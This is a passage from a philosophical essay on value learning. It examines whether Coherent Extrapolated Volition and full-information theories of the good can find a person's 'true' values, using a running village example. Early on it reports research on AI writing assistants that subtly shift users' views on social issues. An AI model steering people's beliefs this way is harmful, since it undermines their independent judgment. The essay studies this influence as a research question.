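It might mean that only Amina goes without the assistant. An experimenter could test this by taking the assistants away from a random group of villagers. But those villagers would still talk to neighbours who use one, read letters written with its help and hear the words it tends to use. If the assistant has led the whole village to call refusals "unfair", Amina will probably pick up the word either way, and the experimenter will find almost no influence on her. The measured effect could therefore shrink as the assistant's influence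 spreads through the village.

Or it might mean that nobody has the system. Then we have to say what the village has instead, and whether the system disappeared last week or never existed. The villagers might talk to each other more, watch more television or use a competitor's assistant, and each would lead to different values. If the system never existed, people would have different jobs, and perhaps different friends and children. The counterfactual is meaningful, but it has many versions, and choosing one means deciding which history would have been normal. For someone who grew up talking to such systems, it is doubtful that any version describes her values instead of those of a rather different person.

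Data free of AI influence also become harder to find. People who avoid AI systems altogether are unlikely to resemble everyone else. Surveys from before such systems existed are free of that influence, but they get older every year and don't cover new questions. Williams-Ceci's team measured participants' opinions weeks before they used its assistant. This gives a sound comparison for that assistant, but the participants may have been using other assistants for years.

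Small effects matter more at this scale. Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, told Science News (*AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*) that changing 20,000 minds in Pennsylvania could flip an election. Providers also adjust their systems' settings. *Playing with the dials of belief* points out that outsiders can see little of how providers choose these settings, how often they change them or what the combined effects are. An outsider would have trouble even identifying which system's influence they were trying to measure.

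Researchers can still compare one system with another. A provider could randomly give some users an assistant that describes refusals as unfair and others one that describes them as unkind, then check whether the two groups' values diverge. This comparison is well defined however many people use AI, especially if the provider assigns whole villages so that neighbours get the same version. If the two groups end up with the same values, that choice of words probably made little difference. If they diverge, the wording influenced them, but the experiment can't show which group is closer to what its members would have valued without either assistant.

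## What extrapolated volition takes for granted

Comparing villages whose assistants use different words can't show which village's values have gone wrong. Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) seems to avoid this problem, because a very capable AI system would act on people's improved wishes instead of their present ones. If the improvements removed the effects of a biased assistant or a leading question, it might not matter that people's present attitudes are mediated.

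### Fred and the two boxes

Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, begins with Fred, who has to choose between two boxes and wants the diamond that is in one of them. He asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is there, but it is in box B. Fred's decision is to take A, but his volition, in Yudkowsky's sense, is to have B. Giving him A would not really help him, since he would be disappointed and wish he had chosen differently.

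Amina makes a similar mistake when she condemns the householder without knowing that his well is poisoned. Her volition is to excuse him. In both cases one fact changes the person's judgment, and the person already has the concepts to understand it, since Fred knows what a diamond is and Amina knows what poison is. The system doesn't even need to find out whether she objected to cruelty or to inhospitality, because learning about the poison would remove either objection.

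Yudkowsky then imagines that Fred is a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of artificial intelligence, and asks what code Fred would want a benevolent AI to have. Fred would need years of education, including answers to moral questions he doesn't yet know how to ask. Different educations could lead him to write different code, and he might not recognise the people he could become. Even so, some of his present wishes clearly apply. He wouldn't want a machine to fill the solar system with paperclips, though he may not know what a paperclip or a solar system is. That is surely right, but it doesn't settle which of the possible educated Freds should speak for him on everything else.

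Yudkowsky calls the procedure that derives a person's volition a "dynamic". He warns that the name guarantees nothing, since someone could give the same name to a process that imagines a person, Fred, replaced by a potted plant and decodes the waving of its leaves.

### What each clause assumes

Yudkowsky defines humanity's coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) as what people would wish if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish they were, and had "grown up farther together". The system acts where these extrapolated wishes agree, and it extrapolates and interprets them in the way people want it to.

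Facts reach people under some description, so knowing more may not be a neutral improvement. Someone could tell Amina that the householder withheld two cups of water from a man with a fast pulse, or that he turned away a guest. Both reports may be true, but the second is more likely to engage her concern for hospitality. Yudkowsky suggests imagining that we insert new knowledge into a person's mind and see what opinion results. That knowledge still has to use concepts, either ones she already has or ones that come with it. A person's medium is the language, concepts and practices in which she deliberates and in which others put facts to her. Fred will choose box B in any medium that has words for boxes and diamonds, but Amina's verdict may depend on whether hers includes the word "inhospitable". Even if the system gave her every true description, it would have to choose an order and an emphasis,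 and new words can change what she feels as well as what she knows.

Yudkowsky illustrates faster thinking with someone who plans to reach a banana using an elaborate system of ropes and sticks. With another week's thought, they would find an easier way using three ropes and a teddy bear. He also includes thinking smarter, as long as it straightforwardly extends how the person already thinks. Because this brings in little from outside, it leaves the medium in place. If Amina thought for a century about what hosts owe their guests, she would begin with the idea of a guest that her aunt taught her. She might eventually give it up, depending on what else she had to think with.

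The clause about being more like the people we wish we were depends more openly on culture. Yudkowsky imagines that Fred decides to kill Steve, supposedly because Steve hurts people. Examining Fred's mind shows that he simply hates Steve. But Fred also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he hopes to become a celestial being of pure energy who hates nobody. This hope grows stronger even after he learns such beings are a myth, and the plan would horrify a less hateful Fred. Yudkowsky concludes that killing Steve is not part of Fred's volition.

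Fred keeps his ideal after he stops believing the myth, so the ideal doesn't depend on that belief. But it may still depend on the society that gave him both. If Fred had grown up among people who admired revenge, he might have wished to be less squeamish about killing Steve. Making him more like the person he wished to be would then have strengthened his resolve to kill.

Growing up farther together requires other people. Yudkowsky says the system should not extrapolate the person you would become "if you made your decisions alone in a padded cell". People predictably influence each other, and he wants to include the social forces that make them nicer. He describes CEV as taking into account everything that changes people's choices, including their emotions and their moral arguments with one another.

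The system therefore has to give Amina neighbours and predict their conversations. It must also decide which conversations to include, because Yudkowsky allows that some social influences, such as trashy television, may not be worth extrapolating. The villagers might grow up with a traveller who persuades them that lepers are guests, or with a miser who persuades them that nobody is a guest. The system needs a standard to exclude the miser. If it includes him, the whole village may become miserly.

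People's own wishes are supposed to supply such standards. Before working out Fred's volition, the system checks whether he wants a particular desire to count towards it. But a person can only approve or reject a desire under some description. Amina would probably want her "concern for guests" to count. She might not want her "habit of caring more about visitors than prisoners" to count, although both phrases could describe the same disposition.

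Finally, the system has to recognise when different people's wishes agree. A strong and settled wish held by 10% of humanity might outweigh a weak and confused one held by 60%, so it can't simply count votes. Suppose Amina wants hosts to honour their guests, while a woman in the next valley wants nobody to go thirsty. Both wishes require giving a thirsty traveller water, but only Amina's requires a householder to let in a merchant who has plenty. Agreement about outcomes may be enough in emergencies, when people want the same thing for different reasons, but it is less helpful for writing the rules of a future society, which would have to cover the merchant too.

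### Infants, and where the process starts

A researcher hoping to extrapolate from values that precede culture would naturally begin with infants. Yudkowsky discusses them when explaining why the system should extrapolate humanity as a whole instead of serving each person's volition separately. He argues that nothing in a six-month-old's mind aims at becoming an adult human. Whether it becomes one depends on its genes and on parents who expect it to. A system that extrapolated the infant's volition alone might find no wish to grow up in the usual way, and could turn the infant into a powerful mind of a very different kind.

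Yudkowsky thinks most people would reject this, though he allows that a later civilisation might see nothing wrong with letting infants go their own way. The argument is speculative, but it fits the finding that infants show at most an ingredient of a value. Suppose two infants both prefer helpers, but one is born in Amina's village and the other in a place where nobody receives guests. Each could grow up to approve of their own upbringing. Their shared preference doesn't determine which upbringing improves on it, so the extrapolation also needs guidance from people who already have a culture.

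Yudkowsky says the process has to start somewhere because "one cannot bootstrap from a vacuum". The system needs a workable way of finding out what people want before it can ask them for a better way. He also tells a questioner that extrapolation must climb from the "foothills" of a person's current self. Different starting definitions might lead to different endpoints, each the best by its own standard. Even if the programmers are good people and base the system on all of humanity, how they choose to do so will affect the result.

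CEV starts from people as they are, including everything their cultures have taught them. Yudkowsky never claimed it would find values older than culture, so its failure to do so is no objection to it. He mainly wanted the result to be independent of the programmers. He asks what advice he would give terrorists who were building such a system and sincerely feared making a mistake. He would want them to extrapolate the volition of all humanity instead of writing in their own principles, so he accepts the same rule for himself.

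Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) starts from people's present minds, so it also starts from whatever has influenced them. If assistants have taught everyone in the village to see refusals as unfair, CEV starts from that view too. It can do without a baseline prior to culture only if it removes such influences or there is good reason to keep them.

### Spread, muddle and distance

Yudkowsky proposes three measures of how an extrapolation can become unreliable, though he calls them ad hoc and expects to replace them. Spread is how unpredictable a person's volition is. Amina's volition would have a large spread if she would side with whichever of the miser and the traveller she met first. Muddle is self-contradiction, as when someone would not want a banana if they had one but would complain if they didn't. Amina's volition would be muddled if she blamed the householder for refusing the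 traveller but would also have blamed him for giving away water his children needed.

Distance measures how hard it would be to explain a volition to the person's present self and how firm the steps leading to it are. The table applies Yudkowsky's categories to Amina.

| Distance | How her present self would respond | What Amina decides or would want |
|---|---|---|
| Ground zero | This is her actual decision | To condemn the householder |
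| Short | Would readily agree after an explanation | To excuse him, because the well is poisoned |
| Medium | Would need long education and argument, after which it would seem obvious | To help people in a distant famine as readily as a traveller at the door |
| Long | Would find it incomprehensible | To leave every tenth cup in the well, for reasons that involve concepts nobody has yet |

An explanation requires a shared language and some agreement about what counts as a reason. Distance therefore depends on what Amina can understand as well as on what she values. Suppose a teacher spends the winter explaining to her how famines happen and who could prevent them. By spring she would readily agree to help. Her extrapolated volition may be the same as it was in autumn, because the extrapolation had already allowed for this education, but its distance has fallen from medium to short. The same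 volition would still be at medium distance for a neighbour who missed the lessons.

So distance is largely a measure of shared understanding. That makes it a reasonable safeguard, since Amina can object only to conclusions she understands. But it can't help us find a volition prior to language, because a volition that nobody could put into words for her would be at long distance, where Yudkowsky is most cautious about acting on it. A short distance also doesn't show that a conclusion is free of influence. If the whole village learned to talk about fairness from an assistant, conclusions about fairness would become easier to explain there, whether or not they were improvements.

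Yudkowsky suggests that distance should weaken a volition's power to make things happen more than its power to prevent them. He imagines that our distant future selves have an 80% chance of attaching huge value to cheesecake, for reasons we can't understand. This is a poor reason to urge people to eat cheesecake now, but probably a good one to stop anyone from destroying it. Similarly, the system should not make Amina's neighbours leave every tenth cup, though it might stop them from filling in the well. Later in the paper, he decides these rules may not belong in the initial design, because they could make it too hard for people to agree on better ones.

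If spread and muddle are too great, the system should ask a programmer for help or shut down safely instead of guessing. This precaution is useful against confused volitions, but it wouldn't reveal a bias that affects every version of the future in the same way. Suppose every simulated Amina begins with the assistant's view of refusals and reaches the same verdict on the householder. The spread would be low because they all started from the same view, and we would learn little from their agreement about whether the assistant had misled her.

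### Whether the process can correct its own start

Yudkowsky argues that a poor start need not be permanent, because CEV is only an initial procedure, meant mainly to find out what humanity would want to replace it with. This might be a better way of extrapolating volitions, a constitution, or no AI at all. The programmers therefore need to get the first version only roughly right, just as the designers of a self-improving AI would need only a program good enough to start improving itself.

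History gives this defence some support. Yudkowsky points out that Americans in 1800 would have found much about America in 2000 shocking, and that even most abolitionists would have recoiled from interracial marriage. People have repeatedly come to reject practices that once seemed normal to them. The villagers did so on a smaller scale when they decided that lepers were guests. Their use of "guest" had always excluded lepers, but the traveller could still argue from the idea, so a biased medium can contain what people need to correct it.

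To count as a correction, however, a change has to meet some standard. One questioner suggested to Yudkowsky that a rare group's vision might be better than most people's, and might be what everyone would want once they were wise enough. He replied that the system can only learn what "better" or "wiser" means by looking at the people who use the words. To avoid circularity, it proceeds in stages:

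1. It asks what Amina would mean by wisdom if she knew more and thought faster.
2. It extrapolates her towards being wise in that sense, and asks this wiser Amina what she means by wisdom.
3. It repeats the second step, keeping track of the growing distance, until her answer stops changing.

This avoids asking what she would mean by wisdom if she were already wiser, but it doesn't guarantee that everyone will reach the same view. People in one village might think wisdom lies in understanding and keeping their ancestors' customs, while people in another think it lies in questioning them. More knowledge might bring their views together, for instance if the first village learned that its customs were recent inventions. But it might also make the first village better at interpreting its customs and the second better at criticising them. Each process could then settle on a view of wisdom that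 is wise by its own standard. Stability shows only that the people who hold a view no longer want to revise it, which could be equally true of a village the miser had won over.

Yudkowsky accepts that there may be several such endpoints and is content with any of them, as long as it is a nice place to live. Someone still has to decide whether it is, so he considers appointing a "Last Judge" who would look at the predicted outcome and answer only yes or no. But he also thinks that even a very good future would contain something to horrify people today, so the judge could easily reject a real improvement. A judge who learned to disregard that horror might also approve a disaster.

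Every version of the correction relies on standards that people already have or that develop from those. Self-revision could still remove errors that people would recognise with more knowledge and thought, which may include many of their worst ones. But if a bias has also shaped their idea of what counts as an improvement, the process could preserve or even strengthen the bias.

### What is extrapolated, and in what world

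One critic agrees that an AI should draw on the wisdom people could acquire, but argues that CEV leaves the hardest parts of the problem to its builders. In one of four thought experiments, the critic extrapolates a robot vacuum cleaner. With a map of the whole Earth and a faster planner, it would clean more floors but never wonder whether cleaning them was worthwhile. For someone who has spent their life conforming to local conventions, becoming wiser should mean something other than getting better at conforming. Knowledge and speed do not by themselves explain how a person comes to reconsider their goals.

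Another thought experiment concerns why the system should consult what an extrapolated person wants rather than what they dream about. The builders need to explain why wanting is different, even though acting on dreams seems absurd. The question is practical in Amina's case. Her recoil, her considered verdict and her actions are all observable, but the system would have to identify which of them expresses her volition, and even predicting all three perfectly would not settle that.

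The builders also have to decide how detailed a model of a person must be. A table of how often each word follows another in someone's tweets plainly captures too little of that person to be extrapolated into a wiser version of them. A language model trained on far more of their writing captures more, but nobody knows whether it captures enough. If a model left out too much, the builders might not notice, because they expect a wiser person to surprise them and could mistake nonsense for wisdom.

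The last case concerns the simulated world in which the person develops. If the builders believe in astrology, they might adjust their simulation until the planets influence people's lives in the ways they consider obvious. A person who lived there for thousands of years would find ever more evidence for astrology. Better measurements of the real world would help prevent this mistake, but society is harder to simulate. If the builders believe that people who refuse travellers water are usually selfish, the simulated Amina may meet mostly selfish householders and learn to be suspicious of them all. Her suspicion would be reasonable given her experience, but the builders would have determined that experience.

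One could have an AI work out what the builders meant by "extrapolate" and fill in the details. The critic replies that the AI might find no clear meaning, since the builders don't know those details themselves.

In the discussion that followed, one reader proposed looking for good ways for values to change instead of the right direction for them to change in. "Good" here would mean what people ordinarily consider good. The critic answered that someone must still choose a starting point and a process, and justify the choice. Both points seem right. People can recognise some bad processes, such as threats, without a theory of wisdom, but they may disagree about whether conversation with a persuasive assistant is a good one.

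Another reader defended having an AI find the answer for us, even if each attempt adds a layer of indirection. Directly programming an AI with what is good is very hard, and would be like installing a dictator even if the programmers chose well. Designing a system to learn values seems less hopeless, and giving it feedback on whether it has learned them seems better still. The reader thought such feedback at least avoids Armstrong's argument that values can't be inferred without assumptions about how people plan. But the feedback itself contains people's normative assumptions, and the reader conceded that the approach fails if people don't supply enough good information at each level.

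Another exchange concerned contradictions, since people often become wiser by discovering them. Suppose Amina believes both that a guest must always receive water and that her own children must always come first. In a drought, she finds she can't act on both. She could give up either principle, or both, or the assumption that households must manage alone. CEV describes a process for working through such conflicts but does not specify which of these to choose. The critic thought people do become wiser this way but doubted that a model of a person could capture how.

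### Yudkowsky's later account

*Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, an article on the explanatory website Arbital, gives a shorter definition. The article's later copy on LessWrong lists Yudkowsky as an editor.

In Arbital's version, people would know everything the AI knows, consider all the arguments as fast as the AI can, and have better self-knowledge and self-control. It no longer includes a clause about growing up together. This makes the process look less dependent on society, but people would still need a language to understand the arguments and a way to judge their validity.

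The article is also more cautious. It concedes that even "know more" and "extrapolate a human" seem "complicated and value-laden", and it recommends against making CEV the goal of anyone's first advanced AI. It includes young children and members of uncontacted tribes among the people to be extrapolated, largely because they will live in the resulting future and ignoring them would be unfair and unkind, not because their values are purer than anyone else's.

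One of its examples suggests a partial test for the influence of wording. Someone prefers onions to pineapple on a pizza, pineapple to mushrooms, and mushrooms to onions. The system could predict what they would ask for after learning that their preferences are circular. If the prediction varies wildly with how one explains this to them, the system should fall back on something simpler, such as letting them choose their own toppings. The same test could show whether Amina's volition depends on how the system explains the facts to her, though only for the explanations it tries.

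A companion article, Arbital's *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)*, defines what is right for a person at a given moment as the result of extrapolating their mind as it is then. The extrapolation starts from the person's current values and takes into account arguments that might change them. It uses conditions the person would endorse to distinguish valid arguments from things that merely change minds, such as a spinning pattern that hijacks the brain. Taking a pill that made you want to murder children would not make murder right, because your mind before the pill determines what you mean by "right".

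This explains why Amina should refuse such a pill, but gradual influence is harder to deal with. Suppose she spends a year talking to an assistant that changes both her concern for guests and her idea of a good argument. In January she could reject the change by the standards she has then, whereas in December the theory starts from her changed mind. An extrapolated Amina would know exactly how the assistant had influenced her and might decide to undo it, but she would decide using standards the assistant had helped to form.

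## Whether an ideally informed self can serve as the standard

An extrapolated Amina differs from the actual one in several ways at once, so it is hard to tell which change produced her verdict. Philosophers have long discussed a simpler idealisation that changes only what a person knows. On a full information account, something is good for Amina if she would want it once she fully understood her options. The idea goes back at least to John Stuart Mill, who thought we should ask people who know both of two pleasures which is better. If facts alone could improve Amina's attitudes, a value learner could work out what she would want if she knew the truth, without needing a theory of wisdom or a simulated village.

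### Brandt's cognitive psychotherapy

Richard Brandt made the most explicit attempt to let facts act directly on a person. In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), he proposed that "good" should mean "rational to desire", and that a desire is rational if the person would have it after a process he called cognitive psychotherapy. As Velleman (1988) describes it in *Brandt's Definition of "Good"*, the person draws on the science of her day, publicly accessible evidence and logic. She then repeatedly and vividly pictures every piece of this information that would affect a particular desire. This is Brandt's value-free reflection, which rules out rewards, punishments, evaluative language and appeals to prestige. Brandt took from psychotherapy only the practice of confronting people with facts and logic, and the process doesn't require a therapist.

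Suppose Amina feels uneasy whenever a visitor leaves without eating, because her aunt used to scold her for neglecting guests. She repeatedly pictures a visitor who has already had dinner and goes home happy. If the unease fades, her wish to feed every visitor was irrational in Brandt's sense, but if it persists after many repetitions, the wish is rational, even though it came from her aunt's scolding.

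Brandt accepted this consequence. *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I* quotes him as counting a desire irrational only to the extent that repeated reflection "would actually diminish it". Amina's desire might therefore count as irrational if it came from a mild scolding but rational if it came from a severe one, just because the severe scolding made the desire harder to diminish. The procedure keeps evaluative language out of the test but not out of the upbringing that gave her the desires, so its result is at best unforced and may still be mediated.

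*Brandt's Instrumentalism*, a chapter of the same book, objects that Brandt confuses conditioning with reasoning. Picturing contented visitors until the unease goes away is a bit like treating a phobia, and Amina may end up healthier without having learned anything about what is worth wanting. If Brandt replied that a desire survives the process because the person sees that it is worth having, she would need some idea of what is worth having, and he designed value-free reflection to work without one. If an AI system showed Amina contented visitors every evening for a year, it might be curing her of a childhood anxiety or wearing down her concern for guests, and her unease would fade in the same way in both cases.

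### The same facts in a table, a story and a film

Velleman's best-known objection is about the facts themselves, which have to reach Amina in some form. It goes roughly like this:

1. Amina can reflect on a fact only by representing it somehow, for instance in words or pictures.
2. The same facts can affect her desires differently when she represents them differently.
3. No representation is neutral, and the facts don't determine which one she should use.
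4. So what she would desire after reflecting on the facts depends partly on a choice that the facts leave open.
5. Brandt can't settle this choice by calling one representation better than another, because his procedure is supposed to be free of values.
6. So his procedure does not always determine what it is rational for her to desire.

In this version of the case, the well is not poisoned. The householder had forty cups of water that morning, and his family needed thirty. The traveller had drunk nothing since dawn, and the next well was two hours away. Two summers earlier, the householder had given water to strangers, and his youngest daughter died when the well ran dry. Amina learns these facts in one of three forms, none of which uses evaluative words.

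| Form | How it presents the facts | What Amina might want afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Table | Lists cups, hours and distances, with "deaths in household: 1" in the last row | The householder to share his ten spare cups |
| Story | Begins with the daughter's death and ends with a knock at the gate | Everyone to leave the householder alone |
| Film | Stays close to the traveller's face, with a brief shot of a small grave | The neighbours to make the householder open his gate |

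These responses are invented, but any of them would be understandable, and Brandt's rules allow all three presentations. Leaving out words such as "cruel" doesn't make the film neutral, because the director still has to choose where to put the camera and where to begin the story.

Brandt requires vivid reflection, so he might reject the table. That would still leave the story and the film, which are both vivid, and requiring vividness also favours whatever is easy to picture. Amina can picture the traveller's cracked lips more easily than a one-in-five chance of drought next summer, although the chance of drought may matter more. Even if she studied the table, the story and the film many times, someone would still have to choose their order and emphasis.

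Velleman's argument depends on two claims. The weaker claim is that idealisation needs some medium, which is hard to deny, since nobody can think about a fact without some way of thinking about it. The stronger claim is that the choice of medium changes the result, which may be true of only some judgments. Yudkowsky's Fred, for example, will want box B however he learns that the diamond is there. If Amina reached the same verdict on the householder after the table, the story and the film, in whatever order she met them, her dependence on a medium would matter little in this case. Experiments on framing support the stronger claim for some judgments, but most involve brief exposure to a single wording, so they don't show whether the differences would survive the long repetition Brandt had in mind.

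### One viewpoint on every possible life

So far Amina has had only a few facts to consider. Under a full information account, she would have to understand every life open to her. Rosati (1995), in *Full Information Accounts of the Good*, describes this ideal as a "birds-eye point of view" that takes in how each life would look to the person living it. Rosati doubts that anyone could occupy such a point of view.

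Kurt Norlin (1995) sets out her reasons in a review. Choosing between licorice and peach ice cream is easy, because trying one flavour doesn't change a person's tastes. Choosing between a life of sympathetic attention to others and a life of resolute obtuseness is harder, because whoever chooses is also deciding whether to develop certain sensibilities or stifle them. Normal people can appreciate either life only if they are already a certain sort of person.

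Suppose Amina could keep an open house in her village or move to a city where neighbours leave each other alone. To appreciate village life fully, she has to feel obliged to answer a knock at the door, and to appreciate city life, she has to feel how pleasant it is to ignore one. A person who could feel both completely would have to change her character to suit each life, and Rosati thinks she would then have no personality of her own on which to base a preference between them.

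Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, also concludes that the approach is unworkable. He argues that the limitations it removes fundamentally shape how people are able to value things. If Amina tried out her possible lives one after another, her memories of the earlier ones would affect the later ones. She could not learn what it is like to be a villager who has never heard of the city, because she would remember the city. If she instead forgot each life before starting the next and recovered all the memories at the end, she would have to weigh many incompatible outlooks at once, and it is unclear who would be doing the weighing.

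Norlin replies that Rosati shows only that such a person is very hard to imagine, not that such a person is impossible. He also points out that her argument works only against *full* information. One could define a person's good by what she would want if she knew everything she is capable of knowing, and Rosati might accept that. This weaker standard is sensible and removes the need for a single viewpoint on every life, but for value learning it leaves open what Amina is capable of knowing. Before her aunt's lessons she could not have thought about hospitality, but she was capable of learning to. If the standard excludes everything she would need new concepts to understand, her informed self may be hardly wiser than she is. If it allows new concepts, someone has to choose which ones to teach her.

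Rosati also questions the informed self's authority. Even if a fully informed Amina existed, the actual Amina might not care what she wanted. Norlin gives the example of a person who freely points out her friends' faults. To understand how much this hurts them, her informed self needs empathy, which she lacks. Her informed self may therefore want her to stop, but this may move her no more than someone who hates chocolate is moved by the fact that a chocolate-loving version of himself would order the pie.

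### Advisers, imagination and a person's own standards

Peter Railton's version of the account is based on what the informed person would want for her actual self. He says a person's good is what "he would want himself to want, or to pursue" if he contemplated his present situation with full and vivid information and made no errors of reasoning. Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, calls this an advice model. Railton gives the example of Lonnie, an ill traveller who longs for a glass of milk. Lonnie doesn't know he is dehydrated, and milk would make him worse. A fully informed Lonnie would want the actual Lonnie to drink clear fluids.

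This repair answers the objection that informed people have different needs from uninformed ones. A fully informed Amina has no desire to ask whether a well is poisoned, since she already knows, but she would want the actual Amina to ask. The repair also partly answers Rosati's worry about authority, because the adviser is thinking about the actual person's situation, though she may still care about things the actual person doesn't care about. Sobel raised the more disturbing possibility that an adviser who had known vastly better lives might regard an ordinary life much as we regard life after a severe brain injury, and advise against continuing it. Railton's adviser must also be *vividly* informed, so Velleman can still object that her desires may depend on whether she learned the facts from a film or a written story.

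In "Dispositional Theories of Value" (1989), David Lewis argues that to value something is to desire to desire it, and that something is a value if we would be disposed to value it under the fullest possible imaginative acquaintance with it. This gives a reason to prefer the story or the film to the table, because someone who has read only "deaths in household: 1" has not imagined the death. Lewis also avoids part of the argument about viewpoints, because he asks for no more acquaintance than people can have. But he does not give Amina a way to choose between the story and the film. She may be unable to imagine the father's fear and the traveller's thirst equally well at the same time, and whichever she imagines second will probably affect her more.

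One could let Amina's own standards decide. *Integrity, the Self, and Desire-Based Accounts of the Good* says the intuition behind desire-based accounts is that the standards for judging a person's life must not be completely alien to her. Suppose Amina distrusts films because they can make her cry about anything, and thinks the fair way to judge a quarrel is to hear each side tell it in turn. A system that let the traveller and the householder each tell their story would follow her standards. This is the best available answer to Velleman. It accepts that no representation is neutral but holds that one can still have authority for Amina. It also answers much of Rosati's worry about authority, since Amina has a reason to care about a verdict reached in a way she approves of.

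But this repair gives up Brandt's original ambition, because Amina's view of what makes a hearing fair is itself an evaluative attitude, probably one she learned from watching her neighbours settle disputes. Her standards may also conflict. For example, she might believe both that films mislead her and that nobody can judge thirst without seeing it.

### Enoch's question

All these accounts replace people's actual desires with better informed ones. David Enoch asks what could justify this in "Why Idealize?" (2005). He compares the procedure with checking a watch's battery, which makes sense because the watch is supposed to show a time that doesn't depend on it. If whatever the watch showed were automatically the correct time, a flat battery would not make it wrong. Likewise, improving the conditions in which Amina judges makes sense if there is an independent fact about value for her to detect.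 But defenders of full information accounts usually deny that there is such a fact. They think things are good for her *because* she would want them under those conditions.

Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, presents Enoch's challenge as a dilemma for subjectivists, who hold that people's desires determine what is good for them. Subjectivists have an obvious reason to rely on actual desires, but those give bad answers. A woman may long to marry her high-school sweetheart without knowing that they would make each other miserable. Informed desires give more plausible answers, but Enoch thinks subjectivists can justify preferring them only by assuming that some answers are right independently of anyone's desires.

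Enoch also considers the justification that idealisation is worth having just because its results are plausible. He replies that one could, in principle, construct any number of theories to fit the results one wants, so a theory needs something more in its favour. Another justification, which Lewis had pointed to, is that people who are unsure whether something is good for them ordinarily try to imagine it more fully. Enoch thinks they do this because they believe, perhaps falsely, that there are independent facts about value and that imagination helps find them.

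Enoch concedes that his argument doesn't rule out accepting that ordinary thinking about value is confused and proposing informed desires as a replacement that keeps the useful parts. Sobel points out that many prominent defenders of informed-desire accounts, including Brandt, Railton and Lewis, were proposing something of this kind.

Sobel also offers a justification that he thinks Enoch overlooked, which is that informed desires have more authority because they respond to what an option would really be like. Someone who has never tasted pineapple may have no desire for it even though he would love it. To find a person's favourite ice cream, a careful tester would have them cleanse their palate between flavours, make sure they were equally hungry each time and vary the order. The tester doesn't need to know which flavour ought to win, or even which flavour is which. Sobel adds that anyone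 rigging an idealisation to get the answers they already favoured would be unlikely to choose full information, because it is so hard to know what a fully informed person would want.

This reply is convincing for ice cream, and it partly answers Velleman, because tasting a flavour acquaints the person with the flavour itself rather than a description of it. Sobel can also defend informed desires here without taking back his 1994 conclusion, since a good reason to want more information doesn't show that anyone could have all of it. But his argument is mainly about a person's own well-being, although he thinks it extends to reasons for action. Amina isn't choosing an experience for herself when she judges the householder. The refusal was a different experience for the traveller, for the householder and for her, so she can't find out what it was "really like" by trying it.

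A different defence compares values with colours. Perhaps a cloth is yellow just because it looks yellow to people, yet we judge its colour in daylight rather than under a red lamp. So we can idealise the conditions for judging a property even when that property depends on our responses. The comparison shows that idealisation can be coherent without independent facts, but people use daylight as the standard partly because it is convenient and available to everyone. There is no equally obvious standard for judging a refusal. Enoch answered Sobel in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*, pointing out again that philosophers who base values on our responses rarely count all of those responses.

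Designers of a value-learning system could easily make the mistake that Enoch describes. Suppose they try several ways of idealising Amina and keep the version whose verdicts on the householder seem most sensible to them. They are then checking Amina against their own opinion, as one checks a watch against the correct time. Their opinions might be good, but they could have built those into the system directly.

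### An adviser with a brain the size of a galaxy

For a long time, one philosopher's best guess about the nature of value was that something is valuable for a person if, and because, an idealised version of them would have certain attitudes towards it. He came to doubt this view because of problems with circularity, indeterminacy and what he calls passivity.

The problems arise because human values have no known location. He contrasts people with an imaginary robot whose goal of making paperclips is written in one place in its program. An engineer could make the robot cleverer and better informed, then check that the goal was unchanged. Nobody can do this with a person, whose values, beliefs and habits of thought are mixed together. If Amina had the kind of baseline that value learning seeks, a system could hold it fixed while giving her information, and reject any procedure that altered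 it. Without a baseline, the result of the procedure is supposed to *define* her values, so one can't object that the procedure changed them.

He imagines a novel that contains no falsehoods or errors of logic but reliably turns its readers into egoists. An altruist learns that it would convert her too. If full information includes having read the novel, then her idealised self is an egoist. She would call the change brainwashing before reading the novel, but afterwards she would say it had opened her eyes. If the miser in Amina's village wrote such a novel, we could not tell from a full information account alone whether Amina ought to read it.

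**Circularity.** One way to choose among procedures is to ask which one the person herself approves of. This extends the earlier repair that let Amina choose between a film and a hearing, and it has similar difficulties. People may be torn about how to make up their minds as well as about what to do. It is also unclear why a person's attitudes about procedures should overrule her other attitudes, which are also hers. And if her present opinion determines the procedure, she can never be mistaken about which one to use.

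One might therefore ask which procedure she would approve of after idealisation. But this requires some way of idealising her first, and a bad procedure can easily produce someone who approves of it. Someone brainwashed into wanting only paperclips would probably describe the experience as coming to see the truth. The philosopher considers stopping the regress with a large but definite procedure, in which ten copies of a person think for a thousand years and ten more copies check each step, but then wonders why it should not use a hundred copies or a billion years.

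**Indeterminacy.** People may end up with different values depending on which book they read first, even if they eventually read them all. A fully informed person also still has to resolve conflicts among her desires and decide how much weight to give a simple principle when it clashes with a strong intuition. If facts can't tell people what to want for its own sake, full information won't settle that either.

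The difficulty grows with the size of the improvement. He imagines a version of himself with an optimally designed brain as big as a galaxy. He supposes this is closer to what full information would require than an ordinary man who has read a lot. This being shows him its ideal world, where complex patterns of light bounce between tiny mirror-like machines and compute something he has no concept for. It tells him that the computation is a little like happiness, compares its appeal to abstract jazz, and says it is probably not conscious. He could create this world or one full of happy puppies, and the being warns him that choosing the puppies would be a terrible mistake. He can't tell whether it sees something precious that he is missing or has become an alien with a human ancestor.

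In Yudkowsky's terms, this volition is at a long distance. The example also shows how a change of medium differs from learning more facts. When Amina hears about the poison, she can explain why her judgment changed. The enlarged self can't explain its judgment in concepts the smaller self has, so the smaller self must decide on other grounds whether to trust it. One can also ask what an ant or a dog would value if it had full information. One could presumably turn a dog into something with a galaxy-sized brain, but it would be odd to ask that creature whether to put the dog down.

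He takes two replies seriously. The first is that a wide range of procedures might lead a person to the same values. In Amina's case, the stronger claim about media would then be false, and a system could use whichever medium was convenient. The second is that the procedures might lead to different values that still had something in common. Few plausible versions of him would devote their lives to eating bricks or torturing cats, so he can call those mistakes even if his idealised selves disagree about much else. This seems right, and it may be enough for a cautious AI system, which could avoid whatever nearly all of Amina's idealised selves rejected without having to identify the real one.

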